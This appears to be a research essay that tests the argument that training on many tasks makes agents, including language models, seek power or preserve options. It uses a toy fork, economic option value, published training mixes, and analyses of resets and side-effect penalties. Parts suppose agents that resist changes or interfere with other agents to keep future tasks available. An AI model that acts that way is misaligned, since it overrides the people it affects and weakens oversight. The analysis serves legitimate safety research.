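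Scoring the past without scoring actions can have the opposite effect. Suppose the reward depends on everything the agent observes, and two different corridors lead from the junction to each of A, B and C. Going right then has six observable histories, while going left has only one, because pressing a button changes nothing that the agent sees. If the reward for each history is drawn independently, right is best with probability 6/7. It therefore matters a great deal whether the description of an outcome includes the chosen act, as Gallow suggests. A longer description that leaves out the acts may strengthen the tendency.

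Actual training rewards are not random draws over action sequences either. A language model's actions are the pieces of text it writes, and a checker that runs tests or compares final answers ignores nearly all of them. Other graders score more of the text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) mentions a reward model that limits output length and, for some search tasks, another model that scores the response against written criteria. Terms like these need not cancel out as random ones do. A deduction for length discourages detours, including those that would keep options open, while a deduction for deleting files encourages caution.

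Most graders also measure only a few features of the result, which leaves out many permutations. If a grader records only whether the agent ended up on the left or the right, the fork has one outcome on each side, so neither side has a majority. Suppose instead that a grader scores each item the agent holds at the end. Swapping the scores of two items gives another task that favours collecting if every item is rewarded, or holding nothing if every item is penalised. No swap turns a reward into a penalty, so we have to look at the tasks to find out which they use.

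### The Olmo 3 mix

Published descriptions of training data are detailed enough to make part of this comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of openly released language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, go through three stages after general training on text. The last is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The data covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation.

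In an ordinary mathematics task, the model can try one approach, drop it and try another. Nothing outside its own text changes, and the only step it can't take back is the final answer, which ends the episode. Coding tasks in which a checker runs the model's finished program have the same form, as do conversation tasks that consist of a single reply.

Instruction-following tasks come a little closer to the fork. If the instructions forbid a certain word, a model that writes it can no longer satisfy them. In all four types of task, a limit on response length creates a small resource, since text used on one approach leaves less for the next. These choices are irreversible, but they involve wording and length rather than money, access or staying in operation, so the mix offers little that would directly reinforce securing any of those three. If tests found a tendency to secure them in a model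 trained this way, forks in its RLVR tasks would be an unlikely source.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two training mixes that take some of their mathematics from the reinforcement learning data released with Olmo 3. Each covers code, mathematics, agentic tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. Instruction following, which here means keeping to formats and explicit rules, accounts for 49,500 prompts in one mix and 53,500 in the other, or 19 and 21 per cent. When developers reuse each other's tasks, their mixes become correlated, so finding the same habit in two of their models is weaker evidence than finding it in two models with unrelated training.

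### An agentic mix

Agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools, look more promising for the argument. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 85,267 of them in four groups. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the tool descriptions, because DeepSeek did not count irreversible choices.

| Task type | Number of tasks | Share | Choices that the agent cannot undo before it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
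| Searching the web to answer questions | 50,275 | 59% | Almost none, because looking something up changes nothing on the web |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | 29% | Some, such as deleting work without a copy |
| Solving problems by running code in a notebook | 5,908 | 7% | Few, because the agent can usually run the code again |
| General tasks in synthetic environments | 4,417 | 5% | Depends on the tools |

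The shares are shares of the task list. How often training drew each task may have been different.

The software tasks come from real problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the changes that solved them. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the known solution made at least one failing test pass and broke no previously passing test. An agent can do damage there, but the project's version history, where it is available, lets it undo many edits. An agent could probably solve a large number of these tasks without facing a choice that permanently rules out important options.

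The synthetic group has 1,827 environments with about 2.4 tasks each, so each environment has very few reward functions. In the published example, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals that day must together cost less than 350 yuan. Booking an expensive hotel would limit the traveller's other choices, but choosing one doesn't commit the agent, which books nothing and spends nothing. The agent has fourteen tools for looking things up and one for submitting the plan, and it can change the hotel any number of times before it submits.

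Other environments in this group may have tools that change things, so one example can't settle the matter for all 1,827. But the selection process supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek wanted tasks that are hard to solve and easy to verify, and kept only those that the model solved at least once in a hundred attempts. Tasks that reward an agent for leaving itself in a good position are less likely to pass this filter, because that is much harder to check than a finished plan.

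In nearly all of these tasks, the agent can keep its options open by delaying its final submission, because it can change its answer until then. DeepSeek reports that the trained model often verifies its own work redundantly, which makes its attempts so long that they often exceed the limit of 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) that it can handle at once. Training may have reinforced a habit of delaying commitment too strongly. However, DeepSeek does not trace the cause, and the redundant checking wastes tokens, the one resource that every task in the mix shares, so it would be a stretch to read it as a sign of power-seeking.

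An agentic mix could easily contain more forks than this one. In an environment with a shop or a bank account, a payment may be irreversible, and unspent money may leave the agent more options. *Agent World Model* backs each of its environments with a database, which could record such changes. Whether the resulting tasks favour saving or spending would still depend on what their verifiers reward.

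### A checklist for the first premise

1. List the task types and find out what share of training episodes each receives. The number of tasks on file is only a rough guide.
2. Group tasks that share an environment and a grader, and treat each group as one or a few reward functions.
3. In each group, look for a choice before the end of the episode that leaves fewer end states reachable and that the agent can't reverse. Groups without one tell us nothing about forks.
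4. At each fork that remains, add up weight times reward for the two sides. Use this sum in place of the count of permutations.
5. Note whether any task pays the agent for carrying on, or whether all of them pay for finishing.
6. Write down which actions the grader scores, and whether it rewards or penalises keeping things in reserve.
7. Read some high-scoring attempts to see whether the reward really is where the designer thinks it is.

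## Finding out when the agent learns which task it has

An agent that goes right at the fork can get the full benefit of that side only if it knows its task by the time it chooses among A, B and C. If it already knew the task at the fork, it would have no reason to keep any end state open except the one its task rewards. The argument from many tasks tends not to distinguish knowing the task at the fork from learning it afterwards, although the two give the agent quite different reasons for going right.

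### Three versions of the fork

If the trainer announces the task at the start of each episode in the even mix of four tasks, for example with a label, the best policy goes straight to the end state with the reward and earns 1 every time. It goes right in three of the four tasks because the reward is on that side. When the reward is at D, it goes left and gives up three end states that are of no use to it in that task. The agent isn't hedging, though someone who only counted turns would see it go right 75 per cent of the time and might mistake this for caution.

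If the agent sees its task only after the first move, on a sign at the junction or at D, it has to make the same choice at the fork whatever the task is. Going right earns 3/4 on average and going left earns 1/4, so the best policy always goes right, even when the reward turns out to be at D. Here the agent does keep options open because it doesn't yet know its task.

If the agent never learns which task it has, it still has to guess at the junction. Going right and picking any one of A, B and C earns 1/4 on average, the same as going left, so having three end states open instead of one doesn't increase its average reward.

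| When the agent learns its task | Average return from always going right | Average return from always going left | What the best policy does when the reward is at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fork | 3/4 | 1/4 | Goes left (and earns 1 on every task) |
| After the fork | 3/4 | 1/4 | Goes right |
| Never | 1/4 | 1/4 | Either |

Turner and colleagues' two measures belong to different rows of this table, and neither describes an agent that never learns its reward function. Their probability that an action is optimal applies to an agent that knows its reward function before it moves. The POWER of the junction is what an agent would earn on average if it learned its reward function on arriving there.

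An agent that knows its goal has no reason to prefer the side with more routes to it. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can reach its destination by one path if it goes up and by 99 equally good paths if it goes down. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't favour either direction. An agent trained with Rahme's method, which also favours states from which many good outcomes are possible, goes down 99 times as often as up. A training method of this kind can therefore make an agent favour open options even when it has no uncertainty about its task.

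### How ignorance reduces a mix to one task

If the agent's behaviour cannot depend on the task, its discounted visits to each state are the same under every task, and averaging over the mix changes only the rewards:

average return = Σₓ visits(x) · (average reward at x)

The whole mix, even one of a thousand tasks, is then equivalent to a single task whose reward at each state is the weighted average of the original tasks' rewards there. For the even mix, that reward is 1/4 at every end state. For the lopsided mix, with 70 per cent of the weight on D, it is highest at D, so the agent should go left.

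The single average task may still give the agent a reason to preserve options or resources. If a flat battery would cut every episode short, charging it helps whether or not the agent knows what it is supposed to find. But the variety of tasks doesn't strengthen that reason. Replacing the tasks with their average assumes that they share one environment and that nothing the agent sees during the episode, including its rewards, reveals which task it has.

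### The value of choosing later

Option value, the gain from choosing after learning the task, has a simple formula. If R(x) is the reward at end state x under the task the trainer has drawn, then for any set of reachable end states

option value = E[maxₓ R(x)] − maxₓ E[R(x)]

The expectation of the maximum is the agent's average reward when it sees the task before choosing an end state. If it must choose without knowing the task, the most it can get on average is the maximum of the expectation. The option value is the difference between the two. At the junction they are 3/4 and 1/4, so the option value is 1/2. At D they are both 1/4, so the option value is 0.

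Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, derive the same expression for decisions about developing land. Option value can't be negative, because an agent that sees the task can always do what it would have done without seeing it. They also point out that the result doesn't depend on risk aversion, so an agent that cares only about its expected reward has the same reason to wait. Option value is zero if one end state is at least as good as the others under every task. Adding tasks to a mix therefore raises it only if no single reachable end state is best under every task in the new mix.

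The agent may also learn its task only some of the time. Let the sign at the junction work with probability λ and be blank otherwise. Going right then earns

λ · 3/4 + (1 − λ) · 1/4 = 1/4 + λ/2

while going left still earns 1/4. The advantage of going right is λ/2. If the sign works in one episode out of ten, the advantage is only 0.05, although the agent can reach exactly the same end states as before.

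With uneven weights, option value may have to make up for a higher reward on the other side. Suppose D has 40 per cent of the weight and A, B and C have 20 per cent each. Going right earns 0.2 + 0.4λ and going left earns 0.4, so going right is better only if the sign works more than half the time. With a perfect sign, the option value at the junction is 0.4, but going right earns only 0.2 more than going left.

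Fisher and Hanemann explain that option value is the value of information to someone who has already decided to keep the options open. It is at least as large as the value of the same information to someone who can still choose either side. With 70 per cent of the weight on D, the junction still has an option value of 0.2, but the best policy goes left and never uses the sign. A positive option value in a training mix therefore does not show that training will favour keeping options open.

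### Paying to learn the task

Suppose the agent has another action at the fork, which reveals the task but subtracts 0.1 from its reward. An agent that uses it can go to the correct end state every time and earn 0.9. An agent that instead goes right and relies on a perfect sign at the junction earns only 0.75, so information can be worth more than the options that going right preserves.

Asking works because it leaves the agent at the fork, where it can still reach all four end states. Once it has the answer, it goes left whenever the reward is at D, just as it would if the trainer had announced the task. Training in this environment would reinforce finding out the task before committing to a path, and the agent would no longer always go right.

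How much reward the agent should give up to ask which task it has depends on what it would learn anyway. If the sign works with probability λ, asking is worthwhile when it reduces the agent's reward by less than 3/4 − λ/2, which is 0.25 with a perfect sign and 0.75 with none. With a perfect sign ahead, the agent needs to ask only whether the reward is at D, since it will learn the rest in time. Without a sign, knowing whether the reward is at D raises its average reward only to 1/2, because it still has to guess among A, B and C when the reward isn't at D.

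### Irreversible decisions in economics

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied this kind of choice in decisions such as whether to develop wild land. They showed that expecting to learn more about future benefits strengthens the case for delaying an irreversible step. Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, partly because "option value" already had another meaning in environmental economics.

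OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of learning before choosing with a forest that could become farmland. Over two periods, keeping the forest brings a total of 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it brings 140 in either case. If the two possibilities are equally likely, committing to keep the forest for both periods is worth 190 on average, while waiting to find out and then taking the better course is worth 230. The extra 40 comes from clearing the forest when it turns out to be worth little. OECD notes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved, which is the case for an agent at the fork that never learns its task.

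Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn that grows in a remote part of Mexico and might help breeders produce a perennial crop. They put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.111 billion and that of preserving it at $0.763 billion, but preservation still has an option value of $0.328 billion. Developing now is worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the chance of learning would develop if the immediate benefits were greater by any amount.

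But irreversible steps can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend Arrow and Fisher against a critic by separating quasi-option value, which is never negative, from the overall advantage of preservation, which may well be negative. They also distinguish between information that arrives whatever is decided and information that comes only from going ahead. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. In such cases, uncertainty strengthens the case for some development. Likewise, if a client can't describe what she wants until she has seen a working version, her programmer has a reason to build one. An agent that trains on many tasks like this could learn to commit early.

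The argument is cleanest for all-or-nothing choices like the fork. Economists have disagreed about choices of degree, such as how much of a budget to hold back. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, review earlier work suggesting that the prospect of learning often fails to favour flexibility when investment can take any value and benefits are not proportional to it. They argue that the irreversibility effect holds widely and that the real exceptions are somewhat special. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, in which the decision-maker is very reluctant to shift benefits from one period to another. It also finds that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. So when an agent can save any amount of a resource, uncertainty about later tasks probably favours saving more,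 but this isn't guaranteed.

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies choices between menus, where a person picks a set of items now and one item from that set later. Someone who knows she will want A values the menu {A, B} exactly as much as {A}, while someone with a preference for flexibility may strictly prefer {A, B} to either item alone. Kreps proved that such choices can be represented as those of a person uncertain about her future tastes. The calculation at the junction has the same form, with tasks in place of tastes.

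Kreps's theorem shows only that the person behaves as if she were uncertain. Similarly, seeing a trained policy give up reward for extra options doesn't prove that it represents several possible tasks internally. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) extended the theory so that choices between richer menus identify an essentially unique set of possible future preferences. Their version also lets the person sometimes prefer commitment, as a dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves no dessert. Under either theory, a rational agent need not prefer to keep options open.

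### Tasks the agent has not learned to recognise

So far the trainer has decided what the agent knows, but an agent can also be ignorant because it has seen too few examples, even if it can observe everything it needs. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time, or follow a picture of a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads the maps of new zoos more than 5 per cent of the time, it would have done better to look through the windows.

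Ghosh and colleagues model this as an epistemic POMDP. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is an environment whose current state contains everything the agent needs to choose well. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, some of that information is hidden. Many MDPs fit the limited set of examples the agent trained on. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP takes place in one of these MDPs, drawn with a probability that reflects the training evidence, and the agent isn't told which. If those probabilities start from a correct prior, a policy's average return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

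The same problem can arise in the fork. Suppose the agent sees a picture of the correct end state before it moves, and the junction also has a plain sign. In training the agent recognises every picture, so following the picture earns 1 and always going right earns 3/4. On new pictures it is correct with probability q. An agent that follows the picture all the way to an end state then earns q, and if q is below 3/4 it would do better to go right and read the sign. Hedging would help at test time, but the agent had no reason to learn it in training, where it could read every picture.

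An experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows how much this can hurt performance. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures of clothing to name each item, with a penalty of 1 for every wrong guess and up to 20 guesses per picture. With the standard method, the agent learned a fixed answer for each picture. When it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same answer until time ran out. Agents that guessed at random after the first mistake, or tried the remaining labels from most to least likely, did just as well in training and better on the test. Each wrong guess ruled out a label, but the trained policy didn't use this information because the agent had stopped making wrong guesses in training.

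They also prove that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are suboptimal in every environment. Their example has two equally likely environments and three actions. Staying always earns 0. One switch earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, and the other switch earns the reverse. An agent that knew its environment would always use the switch that earns 1. An agent that doesn't know loses 0.5 on average each time it tries either switch, so the best it can do without memory is to stay, even though staying is suboptimal in both environments.

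This result depends on the restriction to policies without memory. An agent that sees and remembers its rewards could try one switch, lose 0.5 on average, and then earn 1 at every later step with whichever switch works. This is better than staying if the discount factor is above 1/3. The action that reveals the task at the fork is a simpler example that doesn't need this restriction. It is suboptimal in each of the four tasks, because an agent that knew the task would earn 1 instead of 0.9, but it is the best action for an agent that doesn't know the task.

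In the argument from many tasks, counting the reward functions under which an action is optimal can therefore make the action look worse or better than it is. The action that reveals the task is optimal under none of them. Ghosh and colleagues describe an action that earns 1 in nearly all environments but loses a large amount in the rest. If it earns 1 in 99 per cent of environments and loses 100 in the other 1 per cent, always taking it loses 0.01 per step on average. Choosing between it and doing nothing with equal probability loses half as much.

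To reduce the problem, they trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised each for differing from a combination of all four. On new levels of four video games, this approach did better than a standard method on three and about as well on the fourth. They had picked games with a large gap between training and test scores, so the result provides little evidence of how common the problem is. Still, it suggests that developers may have to train policies deliberately to handle uncertainty well.

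### What a prompt leaves open

A language model's prompt usually states its task. With a typical mathematics problem from the Olmo 3 mix, the model reads the question before it writes anything, as in the fork with an announced task. Training on many thousands of such problems doesn't by itself give the model a reason to hedge. But the prompt may leave the model uncertain about the grader, the user's later requests or the user's real aim, and each kind of uncertainty has a different effect.

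A coding model often can't see the tests that will score its program. If it learns nothing more about them before it submits, the possible graders are equivalent to a single grader that averages their scores, and the best program is the one that scores highest on average. That program may handle two readings of an ambiguous instruction, but this is a compromise rather than a way of keeping options open, because the model never gets to choose between the readings.

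Later requests can make it valuable to keep options open. A user may ask an assistant to tidy a folder and, several messages later, ask for an old draft. The assistant can still supply the draft if it archived it, but not if it deleted it. Training can reinforce this kind of care if episodes include the second request and its reward also counts towards the earlier action. If the training mix contained only single requests, archiving the draft would never earn extra reward.

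When the user's aim is unclear, the model may be able to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested this with deliberately vague versions of real software problems. The models had difficulty telling vague instructions from complete ones, but when they did interact with the user on a vague task, they obtained vital information and performed up to 74 per cent better than without interaction. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that using tools too early may cause irreversible mistakes, and reports that existing training pipelines give little guidance on clarification. For an agent that could make such mistakes, asking first is equivalent to giving up 0.1 at the fork.

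In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an agent questions a simulated user before starting a software task. As the agent asks more questions, its performance often levels off or falls, and the burden on the user rises. The paper also examines which questions users can answer, which affects whether asking is worthwhile. Suppose the junction has a perfect sign, and asking at the fork reduces the reward by 0.1 but brings an answer only with probability a. Asking first then earns 0.75 + 0.25a − 0.1, which beats going right without asking only if a is above 0.4.

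Several recent methods reward the questions directly. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with a language model that judges the quality of clarifying questions, and reports more successful tasks with shorter dialogues. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models either to question every request or to ask vaguely. They add a reward or penalty at the end of the episode, depending on whether the request was in fact ambiguous, and a reward for each useful reply:

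information gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A separate model that doesn't change during training supplies both probabilities. A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 1/4 to 1 has a gain of log 4, or about 1.39.

Information gain differs from the value of information. At the fork with a perfect sign ahead, a reply that rules out B makes the correct answer more probable but doesn't help the agent, which would still go right and would have learned about B at the junction anyway. A model trained with these rewards may therefore ask questions because asking was rewarded, whether or not an important choice depends on the answer. Frequent questions would not be good evidence that it has learned to preserve options.

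To apply the three cases to a real mix of tasks, we need to know which tasks are unclear and when the missing information arrives. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses tasks labeled 1 if the goal is underspecified and 0 if it isn't. A developer could use such labels to find the underspecified tasks, then check whether the agent can make an irreversible choice in them before it learns what the user wants. It usually can't in a mathematics problem with a missing condition, because it can rewrite its working until it submits. The value of waiting could be large in a task where the agent can delete files or make payments before the user has replied.

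## Checking episode length, discounting and resets

To keep an option open, an agent often has to do something extra first, such as take a longer route or use steps to prepare, and the gain comes later. Discounting shrinks that gain, and the agent loses it entirely if the episode ends first or a reset undoes what the agent was saving.

### How long a detour discounting allows

Suppose the agent sees its task only after the fork, on a perfect sign, and the right-hand path is k steps longer than the left. The extra steps multiply the average of 3/4 from always going right by γᵏ, while always going left still averages 1/4, so going right is better while

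(3/4) · γᵏ > 1/4, or γᵏ > 1/3

This limit allows a detour of up to 10 extra steps at γ = 0.9 and 109 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, the case the average-reward theorem covers, no detour is too long. If the trainer announces the task before the fork, the limit doesn't apply, because only one end state then gives any reward and a late reward is better than none.

A language-model agent can be trained with no effective discount even when its formal objective contains one. Hu and colleagues include a discount factor γ in their objective, but their method gives each attempt a single reward. The model makes eight attempts at each prompt, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. Every piece of text in an attempt gets the same credit or blame, so a choice on the first turn counts as much as one on the last.

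Other recent methods do discount within an attempt. *MAGE* (2026) describes a way to train language agents over repeated attempts. All the task reward comes at the last step, and the more steps there are between an action and that last step, the smaller the action's share of the reward.

A penalty on output length, such as the one in DeepSeek-V3.2's training, can limit detours even without a discount factor. If each extra step reduces the reward by 0.01, going right with k extra steps is better when 3/4 − 0.01k > 1/4, or k < 50.

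### How much preparation an episode leaves time for

Now suppose an agent earns one unit of reward per step in an episode of H steps. It can first spend k steps on getting a tool that raises its later output by a quarter. Without discounting, the tool pays if

1.25 · (H − k) > H, or k < H/5

In an episode of 100 steps, the agent should spend fewer than 20 on the tool. Steep discounting can rule out preparation even if the episode never ends. In that case, k steps of preparation are worthwhile only if 1.25 · γᵏ > 1, which allows at most 2 steps at γ = 0.9 and 22 at γ = 0.99.

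Hu and colleagues allow 20 turns per episode, so a tool of this kind would be worth getting only if it took fewer than four turns to get. Their limit on text may be tighter. The model can write up to 1,024 tokens per turn but can handle only 8,192 in total, so if it wrote the maximum each turn, it would run out of room after eight turns, even without counting the text the environment sends back. With eight turns, a tool is worth getting only if it takes a single turn to get.

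These figures come from a research project that trained a three-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, and they may be a poor guide to how the largest developers train. DeepSeek-V3.2's limit of 128,000 tokens is nearly sixteen times the limit in Hu and colleagues' runs. Even a fifth of it, 25,600 tokens, is about three times their whole limit. The two projects differ too much for this comparison to show how fast episodes are lengthening, but a developer who raises the limit can make more preparation worthwhile without changing any task's reward.

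The H/5 rule assumes that more output brings more reward. Many agentic tasks are graded pass or fail, so saving time matters only if time is short. Suppose a job takes 25 steps without the tool and 20 with it, and getting the tool takes 3. The tool changes the outcome only when the limit is 23 or 24 steps. With a lower limit the agent fails either way, and with a higher one it can finish without the tool. A tool that also makes the result more likely to be correct would help under a wider range of limits.

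### What a reset erases

A robot carrying a box across a room can save time by knocking over a vase. Suppose the time saved is worth 0.05, and the next task needs the vase with probability 0.2 and pays 1 if the vase is intact. Let c be the chance that the vase stays as the robot left it and that training credits the later reward to the earlier choice. Sparing the vase pays only if

0.2 · c > 0.05, or c > 0.25

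In ordinary episodic training, c is zero for two reasons. First, the reset puts an intact vase back before the next episode. Second, the return stops at the end of the episode. Even if the vase stayed broken, the resulting failure would lower the return of a later episode, so training would discourage what the robot did in that episode, not the carelessness that broke the vase.

Resets for software agents can be just as thorough. If every attempt starts in a fresh container, a sealed-off working copy of a computer system, the reset restores deleted files and erases any passwords the agent stored there. Each task's return then includes no reward from later tasks, even though the training mix may contain thousands of them. The agent still has a reason to avoid breaking a vase or deleting a file that it may need later in the same episode.

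In reset-free training, the agent keeps working in the same environment and nobody puts things back. If the return also continues from one task to the next, only discounting reduces the value of later reward. Sparing the vase then gives a higher return if the later reward is at most 13 steps away at γ = 0.9, or 137 at γ = 0.99. But a trainer could leave the room alone and still cut off the return after each task. The robot would then find more and more broken vases but would never get a training signal against breaking them.

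A trainer can also put several tasks into one long episode and reset only at the end. If the episode contains two tasks and the robot can't tell which one it is on, the probability that another task follows is 1/2. That is enough to make sparing the vase worthwhile when training gives full credit for the second task. A robot that can count the tasks should still break the vase during the second, because no task follows it.

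### Credit across attempts and tasks

Some recent training methods for language models extend credit beyond a single attempt. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let a model make up to three attempts at the same task, stopping as soon as it succeeds. Every attempt begins from the same initial state, but the model keeps a record of its earlier attempts and its written reflections on them. By default, an action in the first attempt gets credit for

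the rest of attempt 1 + 0.6 · (return of attempt 2) + 0.36 · (return of attempt 3)

A failed first attempt can therefore earn credit if the model learns something from it that leads to a later success. In MineSweeper, a puzzle about locating hidden mines, the trained model succeeded on its first attempt 44.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.0 per cent for the best model trained in the ordinary way. Within three attempts, it succeeded 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent. In a simulated shopping task, the trained model also did worse on the first attempt (67.8 per cent against 73.4) but better within three (89.1 against 75.2). In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it did slightly better on the first attempt too, so improving later success didn't always mean giving up early success.

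This is good evidence that credit across episodes can make an agent put effort into gathering information for later episodes. Such credit wouldn't teach the agent to avoid damage like breaking the vase, because the vase is whole again in the next attempt and only the model's notes carry over.

*MAGE* puts still more weight on later attempts by scoring each one on its improvement over the one before. If there are two attempts with rewards R₁ and R₂ and a factor of 0.6 between them, actions in the first get credit for R₁ + 0.6 · (R₂ − R₁), which equals 0.4R₁ + 0.6R₂. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule they would get R₁ + 0.6R₂. Suppose exploring reduces the first reward by 0.3. It pays under the improvement rule if it raises the second reward by more than 0.2, whereas under Jiang and colleagues' rule the second reward has to rise by more than 0.5. (Both figures leave out discounting within attempts.)

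The later task can also be a different one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) train a model on pairs of similar tasks in which it operates everyday apps through code. The model can save a piece of code from the first task as a "skill" and use it in the second. If it succeeds at both tasks and uses a skill from the first in the second, it earns an extra reward of 1 for the first task.

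Suppose writing reusable code lowers the chance of success on the first task from 0.7 to 0.6, and let u be the chance that the second task then succeeds with the saved skill. The first task's average reward is then 0.6 · (1 + u), which is better than 0.7 if u is above 1/6. The library starts empty for each new pair of tasks, so saving a skill during the second task earns no extra reward.

On one test set, the trained agent completed 72.0 per cent of tasks in an average of 12.1 steps. A comparison model trained without the library completed 69.2 per cent in 16.4 steps. Wang and colleagues first trained their model on examples from more advanced models because it used the library poorly when they relied on prompts. Credit across tasks may therefore explain only part of the gain. They also rewarded reuse directly, so the result shows that a trainer can teach an agent to prepare for a later task,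 but not that training on a broad mix of tasks would do so without such a reward.

### When a short horizon fails to hide later benefits

Cutting off the return at the end of an episode doesn't always stop training from finding later benefits. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner still would not pick up the behaviour even with ample training. A short horizon hides the benefits of sparing the vase if the room persists between episodes, whereas a complete reset removes those benefits.

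The test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating reduces the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. The agent should cooperate if training gives the next step a weight above 1/2, and defect if the discount factor γ is 0. With γ = 0, a standard learning method almost always learned to defect, as intended.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has been cooperating collects the benefit of its previous move when learners are compared, so it tends to score well and get copied. Large populations with frequent comparisons often ended up cooperating, even though each learner's discount factor was still zero.

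Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes failed even without any such outer selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it tended to repeat its moves, its data contained many cases of cooperation after cooperation, which pays 0, and defection after defection, which pays −1/2. Its estimates therefore mixed the effect of the current move with that of the previous one.

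As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited the next learner to arrive. In most tests, this brought cooperation close to its level without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in one setting with ten learners. The remedy did not work well in their simulated news recommender. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also caused larger shifts in users' interests, which can make their clicks easier to predict. They designed the simulation to produce such shifts, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in real recommenders.

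Developers who compare several training runs and keep the best may create a similar outer selection. A check for a leak should establish whether anything in the environment outlasts an episode, such as a shared server or a database that nobody restores, and whether later performance affects which model the developer keeps. If the reset is complete, the environment carries no benefit into later episodes for selection to act on, though a habit stored in the policy survives.

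### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

A trainer can also reward an agent for keeping later tasks achievable, even if those tasks are never run. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues propose this in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) to discourage unnecessary damage. A designer can easily reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but can't list everything the robot should avoid breaking on the way. Krakovna and colleagues therefore treat the current task as the first of two. The second is unknown and starts from wherever the first leaves off, with no reset in between.

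At each state s, the agent gets an auxiliary reward on top of its task reward:

auxiliary reward(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i. Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs to reach that goal from s, so it is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if the agent can't get there. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, because they treat γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. The factor β sets how much future tasks count.

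In the vase example, β takes the place of c. If we ignore delay, the agent does better by sparing the vase when β is above 0.25. For each agent, Krakovna and colleagues tried values of β from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest that still let it do the current task. Future tasks could therefore count for far more than they would even if the vase were certain to persist, so the experiments show what happens when the credit for later tasks is strong.

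An older approach rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state. This is the special case with only one possible future task, and it fails when the current task requires something irreversible. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, which forfeits the whole reward for reversibility, so setting the kitchen on fire wouldn't reduce that reward any further. With many possible future tasks, a kitchen fire rules out far more of them than a broken egg does.

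### Interference with other agents

The same reward can lead the agent to interfere with events it didn't cause. If a person is about to eat some food, every future task that involves the food will soon be impossible. The agent can keep those tasks available by taking the food away.

Krakovna and colleagues define interference by comparison with a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. An auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if, with no current task to do, some other policy earns more of it than the baseline does. Their smallest example has two states. By default, the agent moves from state 0 to state 1 and can never go back, but it can choose to stay in state 0, from which it can reach either. Staying earns more auxiliary reward if

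F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With γ = 0.99, the agent prefers to stay unless state 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as state 0 to be the next goal. So an agent with this reward will resist most changes that close off a possibility, unless the current task gives it a reason to accept them.

To correct this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start of the episode. Both agents try to reach the future goal, and the real agent gets the reward only when both have reached it. If nothing in the environment is random, the value of each future task is the lower of the two agents' values. Deviating from the baseline can lower this value but can't raise it above the reference agent's, so the real agent no longer has an incentive to interfere. It gains nothing by saving the food, because the reference agent let the person eat it.

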